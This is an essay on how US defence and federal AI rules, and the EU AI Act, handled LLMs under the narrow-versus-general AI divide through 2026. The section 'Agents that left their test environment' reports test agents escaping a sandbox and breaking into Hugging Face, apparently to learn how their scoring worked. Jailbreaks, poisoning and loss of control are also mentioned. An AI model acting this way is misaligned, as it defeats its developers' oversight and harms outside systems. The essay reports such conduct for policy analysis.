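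Much of the advice works for LLMs anyway, because it concerns AI applications. A chatbot that answers questions about mortgages has a specific purpose even if the model behind it does not, so a bank regulator can weigh its costs and benefits as the memorandum recommends. Vought also warned against rigid AI design rules, because the technology would change quickly, and told agencies to re-examine their assumptions about risk periodically. The advice is much less useful to a regulator concerned about the model itself, which may support thousands of applications in different industries.

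It is hard to show that the word "narrow" changed any decision. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the memorandum's scope reasonable, but was referring to the memorandum's separate treatment of private-sector AI. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) says little more than that the department had "no information in response". This is weak evidence about the boundary, because a department with nothing to report would probably have given the same answer under a wider memorandum.

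The wording nevertheless remained in place after LLMs arrived. In April 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) still referred agencies to M-21-06 for guidance on regulating AI outside government, without noting that M-21-06 focuses on narrow AI.

### Weapons that select their own targets

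The Pentagon issued directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a missile that homes in on enemy radar signals could meet it without machine learning. The Defense Innovation Board likewise insisted that AI and autonomy are different, since some autonomous systems contain no AI.

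If engineers connect an LLM to a drone's cameras and let it choose what to attack, the drone falls under the Pentagon's existing category of autonomous weapons, just as it would with an image classifier in control. Its developers must design it so that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and must test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials must generally review such a weapon before development and again before the armed forces use it.

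Other military uses of LLMs fall outside the directive. If an LLM recommends ten targets and an officer approves them all within a minute, the officer has selected the targets, so the weapon is not autonomous under the definition. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, although finding and exploiting software weaknesses is among the things LLM agents of 2026 do best. Both limits existed before LLMs and apply to any kind of program, but they show that a rule can cover LLMs and still miss the uses that cause the most concern.

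The 2023 revision also requires AI in weapons to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which came from the board's proposals. The board proposed that every AI system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", within which engineers test it. This adds a purpose-based requirement to a function-based rule. The team that builds the drone can meet it by specifying the types of target and terrain, but it is much harder to meet for a general assistant that staff officers use for whatever they need.

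### Task Force Lima and the "dual-use foundation model"

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Task Force Lima to assess generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and coordinate its use across the Pentagon. The department closed it in December 2024. Section 238(g) already classed LLMs as AI, so the Pentagon needed the task force to answer practical questions, such as which documents an officer may paste into a commercial chatbot and who checks the output for invented facts. Any institution would have needed time to answer these, whatever it had previously believed about general AI.

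President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, did create a new category. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with all of the following:

- training on broad data, generally without human labels
- at least tens of billions of parameters
- usefulness in a wide range of contexts
- high performance, or the potential for it after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health

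The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and escaping human control through deception. The last is close to the fear that the White House said in 2016 should have little impact on policy.

The definition treats breadth, size and dangerous ability as separate conditions. For reporting purposes, the order also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. A common estimate of the operations needed to train an LLM is

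C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, that the model processes in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so C was about 3.2 × 10^23. The threshold was therefore about 300 times higher. GPT-3 was broad enough and had enough parameters to meet those parts of the definition, but its developer would not have had to report it on the basis of computing power.

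The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Such a model may be narrow, so the drafters evidently thought a narrow system could be as concerning as a much larger general one.

Developers above the thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and its safety test results. These duties applied before anyone had chosen a use for the model, so they needed a category that did not depend on purpose. Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power. The order allowed the commerce secretary to update the thresholds, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

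### Rules for the government's own use of AI

OMB's memoranda M-24-10 and M-25-21 cover AI that federal agencies use themselves. In M-24-10, Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, kept the definition from section 238(g) and added four notes on how to read it:

- the definition includes generative AI, along with other branches of machine learning
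- it excludes software that only follows rules written by people or repeats a procedure exactly
- no system is too simple to qualify
- a system can qualify with or without autonomy or human oversight

The last note deals with the Defense Innovation Board's complaint that limb 1 confused AI with autonomy. The second note reduces the risk of treating ordinary automation as AI, which Dalton later described. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, did both without changing the law.

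During consultation on the draft, OMB received a complaint that the definition was too narrow and inconsistent with Executive Order 14110. In its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), a reply to the 208 public submissions, OMB explained that it had kept the definition to match the AI in Government Act, which required the memorandum. In keeping it, OMB did not reconsider from first principles what AI is.

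The strictest duties in M-24-10 depended on how an agency used the AI. They applied if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affected people's rights or safety. The agency had to record the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, test it in realistic conditions and assess its risks. An agency that had not done this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or waiver.

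M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI". It lists some kinds of translation among the uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. Whether the strict duties apply depends on the consequences of the use, even when the model and the task are the same. They do not apply if an immigration officer uses an LLM to translate a foreign newspaper article out of general interest, but they normally do if she uses the same model to translate an applicant's answers and the translation directly informs her decision.

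This purpose-based rule works for LLMs because an agency knows what it is using a model for, even if the developer cannot list every possible use. Young also counted "inappropriately repurposed" AI among the sources of risk, so the rule accounts for staff finding new uses for a system.

Some duties are still hard to apply to LLMs. M-24-10 required agencies to document whether the data behind a system was broad enough for the inputs it might receive. An agency can do this for a classifier trained on a known set of pictures, but the developer of a commercial LLM may disclose little about a training set that covers much of the internet. Young allowed agencies to rely on a description from the vendor, and to test a system by sending it questions if they could not examine the model itself.

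Young separately recommended that buyers of generative AI consider asking for adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model produce harmful or deceptive output, and for a way to label AI-produced material. A classifier hardly has the hazards these measures address, since it outputs only a label and a score. She applied the recommendations particularly to dual-use foundation models, as defined in Executive Order 14110. After Trump revoked the order, her memorandum's definition referred to a revoked text for ten weeks.

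Vought dropped the term "dual-use foundation model" from M-25-21. He gave agencies 270 days, until 29 December 2025, to write policies on acceptable uses of generative AI, but did not include "generative AI" in his list of definitions. Each agency therefore has some freedom to decide which products its policy covers.

Record-keeping has been harder to adapt. Most agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI, with an entry for each use. A program that detects fraudulent claims is simple to list, but a chat assistant might help thousands of employees with letters, spreadsheets and summaries, which is too many uses to list. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report consolidated information on "certain widely used commercial AI" in addition to the inventory. An office chat assistant is an obvious candidate for consolidated reporting.

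Both memoranda apply only partly to defence. They do not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and the Pentagon does not have to inventory its individual uses of AI. OMB said it left national security systems out because the executive order had reserved them for a separate memorandum. An LLM that helps the Pentagon screen job applicants can fall under M-25-21, but one inside a system for intelligence analysis or military command generally does not.

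### Assessing models at the Pentagon

Congress dealt with military AI models more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) directs the Pentagon to form a team to write a common framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses or considers buying. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security.

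Section 1533 still relies on the 2018 definition of AI, but the team must now assess the model itself, at a level set by the risk of its "ultimate" use. This makes sense for an LLM because the department can test once for faults that will appear in every use, such as a tendency to invent facts, and then test more thoroughly where mistakes would be serious. Congress also ordered a process for submitting, reviewing and approving individual uses, because a model that is good enough for drafting letters may not be good enough for planning a fuel delivery.

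The full assessment is compulsory only for a "major" AI system, meaning one that affects an important information system, supports military operations or the department's other functions, and has at least 500 users a year. A chat assistant for the whole department would easily have enough users, but an agent that twenty specialists use to attack enemy networks would not, however dangerous it was. The number of users gives a reasonable idea of how far an error could spread inside the department, but little idea of how much harm one system can do.

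The timetable is slow. The team had to exist by 1 June 2026, but its framework is not due until June 2027 and the assessments not until January 2028, more than five years after ChatGPT's release. The models in use by then will be several generations newer than those Congress had in mind, although a framework for testing models can remain useful after any one of them is replaced.

The same act deals with hazards typical of LLMs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 requires a security policy that covers "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and data poisoning (the corruption of training data). Section 6603 calls for testing standards for publicly available models in classified settings, and section 1535 creates a steering committee on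 the future of AI. None of these provisions required Congress to classify LLMs as narrow or general.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but it is a useful comparison because it initially classified systems by their intended purpose. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 placed the most demanding duties for permitted AI on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or controlling safety equipment. A developer's duties depended on the purpose it specified for the system.

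An LLM developer could avoid most of these duties by not specifying a high-risk purpose. A small company that turned the model into a tool for sorting job applications would then have to meet them, although it might know little about how the model worked or what data it was trained on.

European lawmakers began to address this gap in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, when Slovenia, then chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed wording on general-purpose AI. In the final act of 2024, lawmakers added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which they defined by significant generality and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The White House report had left this class of systems unnamed in 2016. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations,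 about 30 times the figure for GPT-3, is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must also test and secure it.

Some commenters on M-24-10 wanted OMB to adopt risk tiers like the European ones. OMB refused, arguing that the risk of a use depends heavily on its context and that its own method was simpler. Since OMB was writing for agencies that would use AI, it could leave them to judge the risk. European lawmakers were writing mainly for companies that sell AI, which often cannot know the context in which it will be used.

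### Which rules needed a new category

| Rule | Main basis | Who has to act | New category for LLMs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g) | Technique and function | Nobody; it only defines AI | No |
| M-21-06 | Application, with a focus on specialised tasks | Agencies that regulate private AI | No, though LLMs fit the focus badly |
| Directive 3000.09 | Function | Weapon developers and commanders | No |
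| Executive Order 14110 | Breadth, size and dangerous ability | Developers of models | Yes, from the start |
| M-24-10 and M-25-21 | Effect of a particular use | Agencies that use AI | Only for additional rules on generative AI |
| Section 1533 | Model, with risk judged by use | The Pentagon as user and buyer | No, but models become the unit of assessment |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | Mainly companies that sell AI | Yes, during drafting |

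As expected, the rules based on function or technique covered LLMs, and the European act needed a new category. The OMB memoranda are the main counterexample, because their strictest duties depend on use, yet they apply to LLMs without a special category. Executive Order 14110 is a partial counterexample in the other direction. LLMs already met its general definition of AI, but it still created a separate category for the few models its drafters considered dangerous.

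In these cases, whether a rule worked depended more on who had to comply with it than on the type of definition it used. A purpose-based rule can work when it applies to users, who know what they are using the model for, but it fails when it applies to the developer of a model with no fixed purpose. This explanation is based on a few cases chosen for their relevance to defence, and the inventory rule fits it imperfectly. Agencies are users, but they still struggle to list what thousands of employees do with a chat assistant.

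Most of the changes seem to reflect ordinary delay. Task Force Lima began about eight months after ChatGPT's release, Executive Order 14110 came after 11 months and M-24-10 after 16. Officials needed time to learn about invented facts and jailbreaks, and would have needed it even if nobody had divided AI into narrow and general. The European gap is less clearly a result of delay. Although the Commission's draft did not use that division, it relied on the same underlying assumption, that each AI system has a particular task.

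M-21-06 is the only one of these rules in which the boundary itself caused the confusion. The memorandum combines a definition that includes LLMs with a stated focus that fits them badly. In November 2020 this was partly because policy lagged behind the technology, since GPT-3 was less than six months old and few people outside OpenAI had used it. That no longer explained the mismatch by April 2025, when OMB was still recommending the memorandum. The mismatch probably did little harm, because the text was advice to regulators and most of it worked for applications built on LLMs.

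## What security institutions did once general-purpose models were in use

In September 2026, up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. Before it opened, perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* attributes both figures to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley was promoting the platform, and some of those 2 million may have used it only for minor tasks, such as shortening an email. But unless his figures were badly wrong, most of the department's AI users were using general-purpose models, and a strategy limited to narrow AI would no longer have described their work.

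The figures are little evidence of what the Pentagon thought of general AI, because an army can give every clerk a chat assistant without deciding how far the assistant is from human-level intelligence, just as it could buy image classifiers in 2018 without forecasting AI progress. Institutions' actions on control, research and preparation are better evidence of whether they still thought general AI could be dealt with later.

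### One model for letters and targets

By February 2026, OpenAI had opened its tools to the department's 3 million staff on GenAI.mil, an unclassified network. According to Mail.ru's *Reuters*, a Russian summary of a Reuters report, the company agreed to lift some of its usual restrictions on ChatGPT. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told technology executives that the armed forces wanted AI models on classified networks as well. The intended uses included mission planning and weapons targeting as well as paperwork. Anthropic's leaders told officials that they did not want the military to use their models for autonomous targeting or for surveillance inside the United States.

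Sellers of narrow AI rarely argue with customers about what it may be used for, because each product does a specific task. An air force that has a classifier for finding trucks and wants surveillance software has to buy a different product. The same LLM can draft letters and help choose targets, so the supplier and the customer have to agree on its uses.

The Pentagon's plans for these models resembled its 2018 strategy in their emphasis on speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, headed its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy* (Machi, 2026) reports that the department was to integrate AI across all military functions. Whereas Task Force Lima had spent 16 months assessing generative AI, the new GenAI.mil Task Force is, according to ExecutiveGov,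 a 180-day pilot that places technical experts with operational units to build AI into their daily work and support battlefield decisions.

The administration also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 50 times the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending in the 2020 fiscal year, which the Congressional Research Service put at $927 million. The two figures cover different things, and the $46 billion is a request rather than an appropriation, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much more the government was willing to spend on AI.

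Staff can have wide access to a tool without it changing how their organisation works. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS primer in 2018 and later served as a Pentagon official, counted the Pentagon among large organisations whose impressive pilot projects "refuse to scale". If he is right, LLMs had spread faster in the Pentagon's office work than in its operations.

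### From S. 2604 to section 1535

Congress did more than the Pentagon's adoption plans to bring general AI back into defence policy. On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds's bill, *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the top of the Pentagon. The bill did not pass on its own, but the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law that December, created a very similar committee under another name. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

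| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | "Advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Technology to study | The "current trajectory" towards AGI | The "forecasted trajectory" over several time horizons |
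| What the Pentagon should plan to adopt | AGI | "Advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Technical guardrails as well, and people's ability to override the AI |
| Resources | Includes new funding methods, such as purchase commitments and loans | Funding, staff and infrastructure in broad terms |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

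In both versions, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Both versions also require the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and to send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public.

Rounds's bill was meant to end the neglect of general AI, but it repeated the White House's 2016 division between narrow and general AI. It defined AGI partly as distinct from "narrow artificial intelligence systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains". An LLM of 2025 fitted the bill's definitions about as badly as it fitted the White House's. It had no specific task, but whether it had the "potential" to match people at "most" cognitive tasks was open to argument. A committee limited to AGI might have spent its first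 meetings deciding whether its remit covered the models already on the Pentagon's network.

Section 1535 largely removes this difficulty. AGI still appears in four of the committee's six duties, but the adoption strategy covers "advanced or general purpose" AI, which plainly includes LLMs. The committee can therefore start with existing systems and work towards hypothetical ones without agreeing on where general AI begins. To define AI itself, Congress reused the broad definition in section 238(g) of the 2019 act.

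The committee must form a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", but the word "existing" is ambiguous. If it refers to December 2025, when the act became law, the policy covers GPT-6 Astra. If it refers to the date of each meeting, the policy covers only the next generation of models, and a system is no longer covered once it is released. The other duties would probably still apply to such a system, so the ambiguity matters less than the gap in Vought's draft memorandum of 2020, which would have excluded the most capable AI.

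The act does not define AGI, so readers have to find a definition elsewhere. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's, under which AGI matches or exceeds people "across any task". That is far stricter than Rounds's "most cognitive tasks". Someone who read both the news report and the original bill could reasonably have formed two different ideas of what the committee was preparing for.

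There seems to be no public report that the committee has met. If the Pentagon set it up on time and followed the timetable, the committee should have met at least twice by December 2026. The act does not require it to announce its meetings, so the first public evidence may be the report due in January. If that report does not appear, the committee will look more like a gesture than a change of priorities.

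The committee is also temporary. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027, 21 months after the deadline for creating it, and section 1535 itself provides no money. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council had wanted regular reports on milestones towards general AI. The committee would do only part of that job, because it expires after one report to Congress, unless Congress renews it or another body takes over.

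Congress required senior officers to study AGI without waiting for experts to agree that it was close. At the time, the latest published round of the large survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that AGI could be left alone because it was decades away.

### AGI in the bills for 2027

With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists two more proposals from members of Congress for the Senate's next defence authorisation bill. One would require the Pentagon's annual report on China's armed forces to assess the country's progress towards AGI. The other would make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

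Representative Pat Harrigan went much further in an amendment dated 16 June. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and wanted to write it into section 238 of the 2019 act. Congress had left both "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence" out of that section's definition of AI. Harrigan would have added a definition of the second and put the term in the section's heading. His text would require the Pentagon, among other things, to:

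- hold war games about crises that AGI could cause, and plan its response with AI developers and data-centre operators
- protect the weights of advanced models from foreign states
- consider controls on dangerous models that draw on the rules for nuclear secrets
- assess whether the Pentagon should run its own highly secure project to develop AGI
- teach all generals and admirals about the state and likely course of AGI development
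- work the findings into military contingency plans within a year

In 2017, De Spiegeleire and colleagues had urged defence ministries to think this way. Several of these items match policies that are much more valuable if fears of superintelligence are justified.

Harrigan also redefined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, cyber attack, persuasion, autonomy, research and self-improvement. A model could qualify even if it were very bad at music or housecleaning. AGI in this sense could arrive much earlier than machines that do every task better than people, so forecasts for those machines would be a poor guide to when it will arrive.

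He also wanted the Pentagon to maintain its own definitions of several "tiers" of AGI. Unlike the levels Morris and colleagues proposed, these tiers would not come from a company that builds the models, although the Pentagon has its own interests because it is eager to buy AI.

The House adopted a Harrigan amendment on this subject by voice vote. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes the amendment as giving priority to tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter an adversary's AI. The description does not mention AGI, so it is unclear how much of the June text survived. The House approved the amendment in a batch of 54, which also covered subjects such as Coast Guard powers and insurance for dental anaesthesia. A batch receives at most 40 minutes of debate. The vote therefore shows that nobody objected strongly, but not that the House deliberately chose to make AGI a priority.

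Other proposals addressed dangers without depending on a definition of general AI. Foushee (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, wanted the Pentagon to review catastrophic risks from its own use of advanced AI, including risks from different degrees of autonomy. Harrigan had concentrated on what China and other adversaries might do, so Foushee's proposal would have filled a gap in his. The House Armed Services Committee's bill included a programme to record, analyse and fix incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the programme would cover development, testing, purchase and operation. An officer could report a system that acted outside its limits, whether it was a classifier or an agent.

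The Senate's version put more emphasis on adopting AI. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, it would create a department-wide "ecosystem" for AI agents and authorise a separate military command for autonomous systems. Congress could easily expand the use of agents and study the dangers of AGI in the same act, through different offices that rarely consult each other.

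None of this was law by the start of December 2026. The House had passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a week earlier Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's bill over military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act together with defence funding, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

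The late negotiations over AI in the act focused mainly on computer chips rather than AGI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such limits can work without agreement on what AGI is, because the same chips can train both narrow and general-purpose models.

Lau and colleagues also mention that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on advanced AI, to require disclosure and audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The audit requirement means that at least one legislator wanted the government to look for the early stages of Good's intelligence explosion, though it doesn't imply that legislators expected the explosion itself.

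### "Super intelligence" at the White House

On 29 September 2026, the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence". Ten years earlier, it had written that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI should have little impact on policy. From the titles alone, a reader would conclude that the government had reversed its position.

But the meaning of "superintelligence" had changed. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. He named his AI task force the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House account of its first meeting refers to "SI companies". Used this way, the term applies regardless of how capable a system is, so it covers the chat assistant on GenAI.mil and perhaps the image classifier too.

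Diplomacy had the same problem. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Either title could cover the same talks, but a historian who relied on the American one might think the two governments had opened negotiations about machines far beyond human ability.

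The task force agreed to address risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity as well as "model control and accountability". It also planned a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A model could cause a serious cyber or biological incident without being general, but "model control" is closer to the old fear of losing control of AI.

The government's measures were still modest. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws. The accord is voluntary, though it provides for outside auditors to assess the safety of AI systems. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Concern about control had therefore reached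 the agenda, but the government's basic approach was still to develop AI quickly.

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed software environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library where developers share models and data. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava recounts the incident in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, an article on the Pentagon's view of the AI race. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

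OpenAI had to contain these agents, find out what they had reached and prevent a repetition, and it could do so without first deciding whether they were general AI. The 2016 White House report had treated loss of control as part of the long-term problem of superintelligent general AI. In 2026, loss of control arose with systems whose status as general AI was still in dispute and which were certainly not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

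Programs have escaped their makers' control for decades. In 1988, a graduate student released an experimental program, now known as the Morris worm, which spread through the early internet far more aggressively than he had intended. Nobody concluded that general AI was near. Breaking into a computer is a poor test of general intelligence, so the attack by OpenAI's agents is also weak evidence about timing. But the worm repeated a few methods that its author had written into it, whereas the agents worked out and coordinated an attack that nobody had asked for. Their broader ability gave them more ways to get past the limits their developers had set.

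Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted in Népszava, said that an out-of-control AI that breaks into websites and damages systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. He accused the department of avoiding its responsibility to assess the risk. Trump considered such fears unfounded and expected people to keep control of advanced AI. Stanley acknowledged that any technology carries risks, but rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". His argument depends on how China would respond to a slowdown and does not establish that the agents are under control.

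The House Armed Services Committee had approved the bill for the incident-reporting programme on 4 June, before this attack, so the programme was not a response to it. Bodies formed later took the attack into account. In November, members of the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party group that intends to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. According to Lau and colleagues, the group would use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find the cause and advise Congress.

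### The case for planning around applications

Much of this activity can also be explained by politicians repeating the words that companies and voters use. AI was a major issue in the 2026 elections, and creating a futures committee takes little effort, while proposing an amendment on AGI takes even less. None of this is evidence about the technology, just as the 2016 report's wording was not evidence that general AI was far away. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* reports that critics of section 1535 see pursuing AGI as a "dangerous distraction" from America's real competitive strengths.

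Some current analysts concentrate on particular military uses. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) recommends that the 2027 act require the Pentagon to uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops AI-based military capabilities. Horowitz's complaint about pilot projects also concerns whether particular tools reach the people who need them. Both positions are compatible with research on AGI, and both concern problems that officials can act on without a forecast of AGI.

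There is a good case for working this way. Suppose a navy wants an LLM to schedule ship repairs. It can compare the model's schedules with those of experienced planners, count the errors, limit which computers the model can reach and leave the final decision to a person. The navy would learn something useful within months, whereas a working group on the strategic effects of AGI might go years without producing anything it could test. RAND's 2019 study had similarly sorted AI by setting and consequences, and its advice held up better after LLMs arrived than most definitions did.

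Planning around applications can miss dangers that arise before a model has an application. A developer was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no ministry had bought them, so an inspection of a ministry's uses could not have found the fault. A thief who copies a model's weights from a laboratory also bypasses every safeguard that a customer has placed around its own copy. Someone therefore has to examine the model and the laboratory as well as the use. Congress moved in that direction with section 1533, which requires the Pentagon to assess models themselves, but only those it uses or considers buying.
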